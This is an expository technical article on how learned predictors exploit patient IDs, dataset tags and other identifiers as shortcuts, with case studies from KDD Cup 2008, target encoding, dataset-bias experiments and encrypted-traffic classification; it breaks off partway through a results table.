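# Shortcut reliance on names, identifiers and dataset tags in learned predictors

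## What it means for a predictor to rely on an identifier

A predictor is a trained model that turns the description of a case into a forecast, a score or a class. The description usually includes information that the prediction should not rest on, which may be a patient number, a company's name or a tag for the source dataset. When such a field correlates with the right answers in the training data, the predictor can score well by recognising the field and repeating the answer that usually goes with it. It can then fail on a patient or company that was not in the training data. Researchers have written about this problem under several names, including leakage, shortcut learning and identity confounding. An early, well-documented case comes from a contest on breast cancer.

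### The patient numbers of KDD Cup 2008

KDD Cup is an annual data mining contest. The 2008 contest was about the early detection of breast cancer from X-ray images (Krishnapuram, 2008, *KDD Cup 2008 and the Workshop on Mining Medical Data*), and Siemens Medical Solutions supplied the data. The training data covered 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. Siemens software had marked suspicious spots, or "candidates", on two views of each breast, and recorded each candidate's coordinates and 117 numerical features that the organisers did not explain. Of the 102,294 candidates, 623 were malignant.

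Contestants could enter two tasks. In the first, they ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be cancer. In the second, they listed as many patients as they could who were certainly healthy, and any patient with cancer on the list disqualified the entry.

A team from IBM Research and Tel Aviv University won both. Its report, *Breast Cancer Identification* (2008), by Perlich, Melville and colleagues, credits exploratory analysis, or examining the data with few preconceptions before choosing a model. The team plotted the candidates against patient ID numbers and found that the numbers fell into separate ranges, between which the cancer rate differed greatly.

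| Patient ID | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% (18 patients) |
| above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | none |

The pattern also held in the contest's test data, so a model could score higher by using it. The ranking score was the area under a curve that plots the share of cancer patients found against the number of false alarms per image, counted only between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms, so a perfect ranking would score 0.1. On data the team had set aside for its own tests, a linear model scored 0.0834 without the ID range and 0.0882 with it. The final entry, which also averaged several models and reordered the top candidates, won with 0.0933. *Medical Data Mining* (2009), by Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, a longer paper from the same team, gives the runner-up's score as 0.089. Adding the ID range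 therefore raised the score by roughly as much as the winning margin, though the two differences come from different test sets.

The ID mattered far more for the list of healthy patients. When the team ranked the training patients from safest to most suspect without the ID, the first cancer patient typically appeared within the first 200 or so places. With the ID, the first one appeared at around place 1,100. The team submitted a list of 1,020 patients, and its report attributes the huge gap between its entry and the next best to the ID.

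Perlich and colleagues guessed that patient numbers predicted cancer because the organisers had pooled patients from institutions that each had their own range of numbers, perhaps a screening centre with few cancers and a treatment centre with many. The organisers later said it was because they had combined data from different time periods to get more positive examples. In either case, the ID range indicated the source of the record, and cancer rates differed between sources.

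Deleting the ID column would not have solved this. Perlich and colleagues tested whether the 117 image features also revealed the source by training a model to predict a patient's ID group from harmless candidates alone. They left out malignant candidates because the groups differ in how many they contain, which would have distorted the test. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, was 0.865 for the group with the lowest IDs and 0.75 for the group with the highest, where guessing gives 0.5. Differences in machine calibration might explain this. The team concluded that every contestant's result was probably inflated, including the results of people who never looked at the IDs. They seem right about the direction, but the experiment shows only that the features contain information about the source, not how much any particular entry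 gained from it.

### Terms

An *entity* is the thing a record is about, and it recurs across records. In the contest, the entity is the patient, but it can also be a molecule, a company or an AI model. An *identifier* is a field, or a combination of fields, that singles out an entity or a small group of entities. The *content* is the part of the input that the predictor is meant to use for the task, here the measurements of the suspicious spot. A *hidden identifier* is content that works as an identifier although nobody meant it to, like the image features that revealed the ID group.

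Developers normally divide their records at random into a *training set*, from which the predictor learns, and a *test set*, on which they measure its accuracy. *In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on test records drawn from the same entities and sources as the training records. Most papers report this number, but it cannot by itself show whether the predictor has learned a rule that also works for other entities and sources.

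In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes appeared in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the location and ignored the shape. Sorting by shape and sorting by location both fit every training picture, so the network could not have learned from the data which rule its makers wanted.

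Geirhos and colleagues define a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The intended solution works on both. One of their real-world examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia. An *identifier shortcut* is a learned shortcut that predicts from an identifier when it should use the content, and that fails when the identifier is new or reassigned.

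Leakage is a related idea that people often confuse with reliance on an identifier. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target that should not legitimately be available to the model. Rosset and colleagues give an example unrelated to identity. IBM wanted to predict which companies would buy its Websphere software and fed the text of company websites into the model. The word "Websphere" was an excellent predictor, most likely because companies added it to their sites after buying the product.

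Leakage is a fault in how the data relate to the task, while a shortcut is a rule that a predictor has learned. Leaked information often produces a shortcut, but a predictor can also rely on a name instead of the content when the name is legitimately available at prediction time. Leakage and shortcuts have the same effect on reported performance. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) explains that performance on the test set comes out too high because the spurious relationship is missing from the population about which the scientists make their claim. The survey found 20 papers, from 17 fields, that document such errors in a total of 329 studies, a count it treats as a lower bound. It covers all types of leakage, so the figure does not measure how common identifier shortcuts are.

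### Three things a name can supply

Saying that a predictor "uses the name" doesn't specify what information it gets from the name, and that information determines where the predictor will fail.

A predictor can use a name to retrieve the outcome recorded for that entity in its training data. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) isolated this effect using smartphone voice recordings from 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease. The researchers shuffled the diagnoses person by person, so that all of one person's recordings carried the same, possibly false, label. A classifier could learn nothing about Parkinson's from these labels, but it could identify each person by voice, without a name field, and repeat that person's label. When every person had recordings in both the training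 and test sets, the AUC centred on 0.95 across the shuffles. The AUC with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled scores, which suggests that the original classifier was also mostly recognising people.

A name can also be a proxy for a real property. The names of AI models often include a parameter count, a version number or a tier word such as "mini" or "pro". *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) used these features from the names, along with the developer and release date, in a regression to predict which of two systems scores higher on a benchmark. The regression got 74.4% of the pairs right, where guessing gives 50%.

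Finally, a name can cue a pretrained language model to draw on what it has read. Shan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to estimate each system's accuracy from its name and five sample questions from the benchmark. The prompt contained no results from these benchmarks. Claude ordered 81.7% of the pairs correctly, about 7 points more than the regression, even though the regression had the developer and date and had also learned from other systems' scores. The extra accuracy presumably comes from Claude's pretraining, but this comparison cannot show whether it reflects remembered scores, general reputation or just a finer reading of the names.

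Some predictors represent identifiers separately from other features. *ModelLens* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses public leaderboard records to recommend AI models for a dataset. It represents each model by a learned ID vector, the pieces of its name, a text description, its size and its architecture family. The ID vector captures how that one model behaved in the training records, and Cai and colleagues call such vectors "useless for unseen entities". Size and architecture family can still be used for models absent from those records.

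A remembered outcome does not help predict results for a new entity. A proxy works on new names as long as the naming convention holds, but it misleads once a developer calls a large model "mini". A cue works for an entity that is absent from the predictor's own training table but present in the language model's training text. In most predictors, a single string serves as all three at once, and the accuracy figure does not measure how much each contributes.

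### When using an identifier is sound

Relying on an identifier can be legitimate. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes models that diagnose new people from personal models that forecast the future state of someone already known. In its example, two healthy people always walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease always walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed does not separate the sick from the healthy here, but it identifies each person exactly, so a predictor that has seen all four walk can "diagnose" every later recording of them. Its predictions are correct for those four people but uninformative for a fifth.

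Gaël Varoquaux, a reviewer of that paper, makes a similar point in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (2017), by Little, Varoquaux and colleagues. He argues that whether a patient's identity is a nuisance or useful information depends on the clinical question. Anyone who sees a patient with a chronic disease for the second time will be tempted to diagnose by recognising the patient. If a method is meant for new patients, its developers must therefore test it on new patients. If it is meant to follow one patient through continuous measurements, it may adapt to that patient, and its developers should test it on later measurements.

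An identifier is a sound basis for prediction when the same entities will recur in use and the developer claims nothing about any others. The identifier must also not be assigned after the outcome and because of it. Rosset and colleagues argue that even the patient ID in the KDD Cup was not obviously illegitimate. If the ID ranges corresponded to regions with different cancer rates, a model for those same regions could fairly use them, although a direct measure of whatever causes the difference would be better. But if a patient's ID fell in a certain range because she had cancer, as seems to have happened, then the ID is a consequence of the outcome and a model that uses it is not predicting anything.

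Perlich discussed the case with students in a guest lecture a few years later, according to the notes in mathbabe's *Columbia Data Science course, week 12* (2012). One student proposed giving the patients new random numbers. Perlich doubted that this would be enough, since patients from one source could have other things in common. Whether to use the ID for a new patient depends on what the model is for. The ID model is no use if her number falls in a fifth range that the training data never contained, but using the ID may be the best approach if her number fits the old scheme.

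Claiming that a model has learned the task is much broader than claiming that it works on known entities. The claim "this model finds cancer on mammograms" covers women at clinics that contributed no data, however those clinics number their patients. The contest score of 0.0933 does not support that claim. Keeping each patient's records on one side of the split would not have solved the problem. The team did this in its own tests, and the ID range still raised the score because it identified the source, and both sides of the split contained data from the same sources.

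Max Little, the other reviewer in the exchange over Saeb and colleagues' paper, raises a related concern. Suppose all the healthy people in a study are younger than the sick ones. A predictor that detects age will then easily pass a test on new people from that study, and everyone may trust the result because the developers followed the recommended procedure. Little concludes that researchers should look for the confounding itself rather than trust any one way of splitting the data. The example also shows that a claim that a predictor works on new cases needs to specify which cases.

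An audit of a predictor has to state which new cases the reported accuracy covers. They might be further records of entities already in the training set, new entities from the same sources, or new entities from sources not in the training set. For a predictor of AI benchmark scores, these would be another result for a model in the training set, a new model from a developer in the training set, and the first model from a new developer.

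## Why training rewards memorising identifiers

Training adjusts a predictor to reduce its errors on the training records, whether the information that reduces them comes from a name or from the content. When the name predicts the outcome better than the content does, a predictor that learns the name scores higher than one that learns the content, and it keeps that advantage on any test set with the same entities.

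### A worked example

Suppose each outcome is the sum of an entity effect, a content effect and noise. If the outcome is blood pressure, the entity effect is a patient's usual level and the content effect is the influence of what the patient did that day. The entity effect is the same in all of an entity's records and has variance 0.6 across entities. The content effect changes from record to record with variance 0.2, and a predictor can compute it from the content. The noise is unpredictable and also has variance 0.2, so the total variance is 1. The training set has nine records per entity.

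The usual score for such a predictor is the explained variance, or R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the total variance. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a predictor that always gives the overall average.

A predictor that uses only the name can do no more than learn each entity's average outcome and repeat it. For a new record of the same entity, the entity effect is in both the outcome and the average, so it cancels. Two sources of error remain. The new record has its own content effect and noise, which together have variance 0.4, the within-entity variance. The average is also slightly off, because it comes from only n records, and this adds 0.4/n. So:

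explained variance = 1 − within-entity variance × (1 + 1/n) / total variance

With n = 9, this gives 1 − 0.4 × 10/9 = 0.56. A predictor that uses only the content removes 0.2 of the variance, so it scores 0.20. A predictor that uses both the content and the identifier can subtract the content effect before averaging. This leaves only the noise within each entity, so the predictor scores 1 − 0.2 × 10/9 = 0.78.

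An entity that was not in the training data has no average to look up. The best substitute is the overall average, which explains none of the variation.

| The predictor uses | Seen entities, new records | Unseen entities |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.56 | about 0 |
| Content only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.20 |

A random split puts records of every entity in both the training and test sets, so the full predictor would score 0.78, almost four times its score on a new entity. A developer who chooses between models by that score will always keep the name as an input.

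The table assumes that the three parts are independent and add together, that the predictor has learned the content effect exactly, and that new entities come from the same population as the old ones. If some patients are always more active than others, the content effect is no longer independent of the entity. The patient's average then absorbs part of the content effect, and the activity data can help to identify the patient. The table also assumes that the predictor outputs the overall average for an unknown name, but a neural network may produce an arbitrary value. Finally, it assumes that having the name does not change what the predictor learns from the content, which is often false.

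### Target encoding

Many predictors for tabular data cannot easily use a field with thousands of different values. Developers therefore often use target encoding, which replaces each value with the average outcome of the training records that share it. This turns the name-only predictor from the worked example into an input column. It also creates a problem, because the average for each record includes that record's own outcome.

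Suppose the outcomes are pure noise with variance 1, and each category has n records. The average of n independent outcomes has variance 1/n. Within the training data, the outcomes vary around their category averages with variance 1 − 1/n, so the encoding seems to explain 1/n of the variance. That is 11% with nine records per category and 100% with one, because the average of one record is that record's own outcome. The averages don't include new records, so the encoding explains none of the variance in those records. Predicting the category averages for new records does slightly worse than predicting the overall average, because the formula above gives −1/n.

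*CatBoost* (Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues, 2017), a paper on a software library that builds predictors from many small decision trees, describes the extreme case, in which every record has a unique category and the label is a coin flip. Developers usually pull the average label of a rare category towards a common value, but records with label 1 still get a higher number than records with label 0. A single threshold on this number therefore classifies the whole training set correctly, while accuracy on new records is 50%.

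Leaving each record out when computing its category's average label can still leak that record's label. Suppose 100 records share one category and 50 of them are positive. The average of the other 99 labels is 49/99 for a positive record and 50/99 for a negative one. A threshold between these two values separates the classes perfectly, even though the category carries no information about the label.

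Out-of-fold encoding avoids most of this problem. The developer divides the training data into parts and computes the averages for each part from the others. *TabPrep* (2026) describes a tool for preparing tabular data that uses this method and by default drops the original category column. CatBoost uses ordered averages. It shuffles the records and encodes each one using only the records before it. The first records get noisy values, so CatBoost uses several shuffled orders.

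Prokhorenkova and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets. Relative to ordered averages, plain averages raised the test loss by 1% to 57%, and leave-one-out averages raised it by 2% to 27%. Setting aside part of the data to compute the averages raised it by 1% to 8%, since less data was left for training. Plain averages did harm because the encoded column looked more informative in the training data than it was.

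A related mistake is to compute the averages from the whole dataset, including the test records, which directly inflates the reported score. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports an average inflation of 0.021 AUC across 1,208 datasets with categorical fields.

Out-of-fold and ordered averages stop a record's own outcome from leaking into its input, but a predictor can still rely on the name. In the worked example, the entity effect is real, so these averages would still explain more than half of the variance for seen entities and none for unseen ones.

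### When the name crowds out the content

In the table above, the predictor with both inputs does as well on unseen entities as the one with only the content, but real predictors with additional inputs can do worse. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained a model to predict how often one search algorithm beats another, given measurements of the problem to be solved. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so stretching the solutions' values unevenly while keeping their order does not affect which algorithm wins, but it changes many of the measurements. The model's R² was 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model that received only measurements unaffected by stretching scored 0.45 on both, so the additional inputs made the first model worse on the stretched problems. These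 inputs were not names, and the stretching gave the model misleading values rather than unfamiliar ones, so the result does not show how much the model had failed to learn from the other measurements.

One reason a predictor might fail to learn the content is *gradient starvation*. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which each training record pushes the network's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that record. In classification with the usual cross-entropy loss, the size of this push is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. With two classes, this factor starts at about 0.5 and falls to 0.01 once that probability reaches 99%. If the name alone is enough to reach 99% on every record, very little push is left for learning the content.

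*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed the theory and proved that when two features are coupled in training, increasing the strength of the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof covers two-class problems with two weakly coupled features, in very wide networks that behave almost linearly.

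In the researchers' simplest experiment, a small network had to separate two curved groups of points. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. The researchers then shifted the points just enough for a nearly straight line to separate the groups, and the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, a different optimiser and standard methods against overfitting did not change this.

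In another experiment, the network had to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The researchers gave a quarter of the images the wrong label and coloured the digits so that colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. The network's accuracy was 91.1% on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. The same network trained on grey images got 73.0%. The drop alone does not prove starvation, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape, which could predict at most 75% of them, and any sensible learner would have relied on it. Better evidence is that a penalty on very confident outputs, which keeps the gradient from vanishing, raised test accuracy to 68.4% with the same training images, although the researchers used the test conditions to tune it.

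*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) derives a similar effect for transformers, the networks behind language models. As the later layers memorise the training set, the gradient that would teach the attention layers which tokens to attend to shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the loss. This holds only if the later layers do not become much more sensitive to their inputs at the same time.

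Starvation should be mild in the worked example, because the name does not explain the variance that comes from the content, and the resulting errors continue to drive learning. It should be much worse when all records of an entity have the same label, as in the Parkinson's recordings described earlier, where recognising the speaker is enough to get every training label right.

Later work limits how far the theory applies. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained a network only on pictures where the background matched the bird. It got only 38.4% right on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. The same network got 94% when plain grey replaced the background, almost as much as a network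 trained on grey backgrounds. So it had good information about the birds but gave more weight to the background. Its earlier training on millions of other photographs may explain part of this.

They repeated the test without such pretraining, on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network got 0% right on images where the halves disagreed. A simple classifier could still recover the harder picture's class from the network's internal features in two of three datasets, but not in the one where the harder pictures were photographs of cars and trucks. When the digit matched the label in 99% or fewer of the training images, the classifier could recover it in all three.

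*Freeze then Train* (2022) adds that ordinary training learns the intended features only if they are much less noisy than the misleading ones. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that a weak shortcut fades as the network learns the intended feature, while a strong one stays. These results are less reassuring for names than for backgrounds, because a patient number that goes with a single diagnosis matches the label in every training record. Kirichenko and colleagues found their exception under this same condition.

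### How easily the network can extract the name

Predictors can also prefer a less reliable feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with two hidden features, a core feature that indicated the right class 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable. They mixed both into 100 input numbers and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal. They measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would, on a scale from −1 to 1.

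When both features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut's signal was strong enough, they preferred the shortcut even though it was less predictive, and in one example the excess reliance was 0.53. Excess reliance was greater in deeper networks and small in linear models. The researchers prove that, in a simplified two-layer network, the preference is absent with linear units and present with the common ReLU units.

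The same pattern appeared in the Waterbirds photographs, where networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. They classified the birds better when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) measured availability directly on Waterbirds and on photographs of celebrities, and found it higher for the shortcut than for the correct labels. They also show that linear networks favour the shortcut when trained with squared error, so the vanishing gradient of cross-entropy cannot be the only cause.

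None of these experiments used names, but they suggest that how a developer presents a name to a network affects how easily the network can use it. A raw ID number is hard to use because the network has to learn about each value separately. Target encoding condenses what is known about the entity into one number that rises with the outcome, which is about as available as a feature can be. The content, by contrast, may be a page of text or an image that takes many layers to interpret.

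### Entities, records and model size

The number of records per entity determines how well a predictor can learn each entity's average. A few records per entity are enough for the name to predict better than the content. In the worked example, the name-only score on seen entities is 0.20 with one record per entity, 0.47 with three and 0.56 with nine, and it cannot exceed 0.60.

Adding entities gives the predictor more evidence about the content without making the existing names more useful. Each new entity adds an average to learn, but the rule for the content stays the same. When there are few entities, ordinary descriptive fields can also replace the name. If a dataset has 20 patients and 19 unrelated fields that are constant for each patient, such as height or year of birth, a linear model can combine them to reproduce every patient's average exactly.

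Very large numbers of rare identifiers also lead to overfitting. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) studied this problem at the Chinese company Alibaba in *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*. Their networks predict whether a user will click on an advertisement, and learn a short vector of numbers for each ID. The main dataset had 10 million records and 22 million different IDs. The 880,613 IDs for advertised items appeared about 11 times each. Test performance improved during the first pass through the data and fell sharply as soon as the second began.

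They describe a mechanism similar to the leak in target encoding. After one pass, the vector of a rare ID already reflects the outcomes of the records that contain it. In the second pass, the upper layers quickly adapt to these vectors, which predict the training records far better than new ones. The first pass is more like CatBoost's ordered averages, since the network processes each record before that record's outcome has affected any vector. Consistent with this explanation, freezing the upper layers after the first pass reduced the damage. Removing the item IDs and the users' item histories prevented the collapse but gave worse predictions than a single pass with all fields. The test data came from the following day on the same platform, so many items recurred and their IDs were useful.

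Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the vectors and the number and width of the layers, but this had no clear effect on the collapse, which occurred even with a single number per ID. A logistic regression, a linear model with about as many parameters, did not collapse. Linear models can still rely on names, though, because the name-only predictor in the worked example needs only one weight per name.

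Other findings about model design are mixed. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) planted artificial shortcuts in four image datasets. Vision transformers relied on them most and convolutional networks least, and higher learning rates increased the reliance. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) found that a network learned the colour of digits before their shape, and that training on smaller batches of records reduced its bias towards colour. At Alibaba, batch size made no noticeable difference to the collapse, so a setting that helps with coloured digits may not help with IDs.

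### When memorising improves accuracy

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a predictor sometimes has to memorise to be as accurate as possible. By his definition, a predictor memorises a record's label if it predicts the label correctly after training on that record but would probably get it wrong otherwise.

The argument starts from the long tail of rare cases in many datasets. A collection of bird photographs includes common species in typical poses, but also many unusual combinations that appear only once. The learner cannot tell whether such an example is an outlier that will never recur or belongs to a rare type that makes up one in 50,000 of all cases. Memorising a rare type improves accuracy on every later case like it, while memorising an outlier gains almost nothing. In a long-tailed distribution, there are so many rare types that ignoring them all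 would noticeably reduce accuracy, so the best strategy is to memorise the outliers as well.

Feldman illustrates this with 50,000 records from 50,000 possible types, where the second most common type is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the records are the only one of their type. A learner that does not fit these records has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible rate, which is about 15% when there are ten equally common classes.

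He also cites results for training methods that protect privacy by limiting how much a model can memorise about any one record. Models trained this way reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7% on house numbers, against 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models without the protection. The lower accuracy fits the theory, but these methods also add random noise, which could lower accuracy by itself. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

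Feldman's argument justifies fitting the label of a rare molecule or an unusual patient even when the rest of the data does not support that label. But the argument concerns accuracy on new cases from the same distribution as the training data, so it cannot support a claim about entities from outside that distribution.

It also requires that what the predictor learns from one example carries over to others of the same type. This is plausible for photographs, because a second picture of a rare bird resembles the first, but arbitrary names have no such resemblance. Knowing that patient 5,000,001 was healthy doesn't help predict whether patient 5,000,002 is healthy, unless the numbers depend on where the records came from, as they did in the KDD Cup.

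## Listing the fields that can identify a record

An audit starts by listing every input field that could reveal which entity a record is about or where the record came from. Some of these fields have obvious names, such as "patient_id". Others look like ordinary measurements, and developers find them only by testing. The list should also state what each field identifies, because one may identify a patient and another a hospital. A predictor that relies on the hospital's identity may still do well on new patients from that hospital, but one that relies on the patient's identity will not.

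### Explicit IDs and names

IDs are usually in a dataset because someone used them to join two tables and didn't remove them afterwards. They also remain in file names, web addresses and row order. In documents, names appear in titles, headers and signatures, so a model given the whole text receives them too.

In a table, developers can find identifiers by counting how many entities share each value of a column. If most values each belong to a single entity and recur across that entity's records, the column is an identifier, whatever its heading. Values that are close together within an entity, rather than identical, can identify it just as well. Developers can also plot the outcome against the sorted values, as the KDD Cup winners did with patient numbers. In text, developers can search for the entities' known names, including abbreviations and former names.

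### Tags for dataset, site or source

Source tags enter a dataset when developers pool records from several places. The tag may be a column, a folder name or a file format. It may also be a pattern of missing values, as when one hospital never records patients' weight.

A table of outcome rates by source shows how much a source tag could help a predictor. Suppose two hospitals contribute equally many patients, and 80% of the patients at one have cancer, against 20% at the other. A predictor that uses only the hospital is right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for one that gives every patient the same answer.

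### Fields that identify only in combination

A year of birth, a sex and a postcode may together identify one person, even though many people share each of them. With 50 birth years, two sexes and 200 postcodes, there are 20,000 combinations. If 1,000 patients were assigned to these at random, with each combination equally likely, about 95% of the patients would have a combination that no other patient shared. Real patients cluster in certain places and age groups, so the true share is lower. Developers can measure it by grouping the records by each pair and triple of fields and counting the groups that contain only one patient.

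An AI model's developer, release month and parameter count may also together identify it, even after its name is removed. In internet traffic, one server's address appears in thousands of connections, but the addresses and port numbers of both computers, together with the protocol, identify a single connection.

### Testing the listed fields alone

After listing the fields, developers can test with little extra work how well those fields alone predict the outcome. They train a model on only these fields, using the same training and test records as for the full model. They then compare both models' scores with the score from always guessing the most common outcome. The regression on AI systems' names described earlier is a baseline of this kind.

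Researchers trained classifiers to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found that a state violated the European Convention on Human Rights. For each of nine articles of the Convention, they collected equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They trained a linear classifier on the procedural history and facts of each case, after removing the judges' names and the legal reasoning. It was right 75% of the time on average. A second classifier received only the surnames of the judges on the case, out of 185 judges in total, and was right 65% of the time. The surnames alone therefore gained 15 percentage points over guessing, compared with 25 for the text.

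The judges' surnames reveal which state stands accused, because the judge from that state always sits on the case. They also reveal roughly when the court heard the case, because judges serve limited terms. Either fact could predict the outcome even if every judge would have voted the same way. The result therefore does not prove that the judges' personal leanings decide cases, although the researchers concluded that the judges influence the decision to a large extent. It also does not prove that the text classifier relied on the judges, since it never received their names.

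The data also record each bench's decision, but not each judge's vote. The Polish judge Lech Garlicki sat on benches that found no violation of Article 13 in 38 cases and a violation in 6. For Article 14, his benches found no violation in 36 cases and a violation in 34. The difference could come from Garlicki's views, the other judges or the cases those benches heard.

The surname test also mixed cases from different years, so most judges in the test cases had probably appeared in training. When the researchers trained the text classifier on older cases and tested it on later ones, its accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%. A classifier that uses only surnames would have no useful information about a case heard entirely by new judges.

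If a model given only the listed fields scores almost as well as the full model, the full model might still rely on the content. A low score for the fields-only model is reassuring only about the listed fields, and only if that model was capable of using them. It does not rule out hidden identifiers in the content.

### Recovering the source from the content

To look for hidden identifiers, developers can remove the listed fields and train a model to predict the entity or source from what is left. If outcome rates differ between sources, developers should run this test separately for each outcome so that the difference does not distort the results. The KDD Cup winners did this by using only harmless candidates.

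The best-known version of this test is a game called "Name That Dataset". In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 images from each of 12 computer vision collections and trained a linear classifier to tell which collection an image came from. On new images, the best classifier was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Some collections had more street scenes and others more single objects, so Torralba and Efros repeated the test with cropped pictures of cars from five collections. The classifier was still right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One collection had more cars seen from the side, and another had many racing cars.

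These differences matter for prediction. Torralba and Efros also trained classifiers to find images that contain cars. The average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with cars above images without them, was 53.4% on the collection used to train the classifier and 27.5% on the others.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game of identifying which collection an image came from, using much larger collections that were meant to be diverse. They trained a modern network on a million images from each of three web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. It identified the source of 84.7% of new images, against 33.3% for guessing. With six collections it got 69.2%, against 16.7% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters still got 72.4% on the three collections.

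As a control, Liu and He drew several artificial "datasets" at random from a single collection. A network can tell these apart only by memorising individual images, and it soon failed as the number of images grew. With the real datasets, training on more images improved accuracy on new ones. So the network had learned patterns that differ between the collections, and Liu and He argue that some of these patterns concern what the images show.

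Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that differences in the original size of the collections' images explain much of the accuracy. Developers resize all images to the same size before training, but this leaves traces that depend on the original size. The researchers tested trained networks on computer-generated textures with no objects in them. When the textures were originally 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, three networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC, the networks assigned 49% to 57% to CC.

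Resizing an image to the standard size and back removes some of its detail. Networks trained on only that lost detail got 88% to 89% right, compared with 84% to 87% for networks trained on normal images. The lost detail can include the edges of objects, so it doesn't fully exclude content, whereas the textures do.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the images by content, using features from the DINOv2 network and no dataset labels. The groups matched the collections for only 47% of images. The researchers conclude that the collections differ little in content, which seems too strong, because grouping picks up the largest differences between images, such as animals versus buildings, and can miss smaller ones that a classifier would use. A linear classifier trained on the same features identified the correct collection for 67% of images, although it may have used remaining traces of image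 size.

A high recovery score therefore shows that the source can be identified, but not what makes it identifiable. To find out, developers have to vary one suspected cause at a time, as Saleknia and Sabokrou did with image size.

### Connections in encrypted traffic

Network operators often want to know which website or application a packet of internet data belongs to, even when encryption hides its content. Several research groups have trained neural networks to identify the source and reported accuracies of up to 98%. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) retested five of these networks and found that the high accuracy came largely from hidden identifiers.

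When two computers open a connection under TCP, a protocol that much web traffic uses, each picks a random starting number and counts up from it by the number of bytes it sends. Every packet carries the sender's count, called the sequence number, and usually an acknowledgement number that tracks the other computer's count. All packets from one connection, or "flow", therefore have numbers in a similar range. Each number has 32 bits, so another flow is very unlikely to have a similar pair. Many packets also carry timestamps, which stay close together within a flow.

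These starting numbers contain no information about the website. But if the training data include a labelled packet from a flow, a predictor can recognise other packets from that flow by their numbers and repeat the label. Most earlier work on classifying single packets allowed this by splitting the data packet by packet, which put packets from the same flow in both training and test sets. Zhao and colleagues also tested a per-flow split, which keeps each flow on one side. The table gives the accuracy at recognising which of 120 websites a packet belongs to.

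| Predictor | Per-packet split | Per-flow split |
|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6% | 77.3% |

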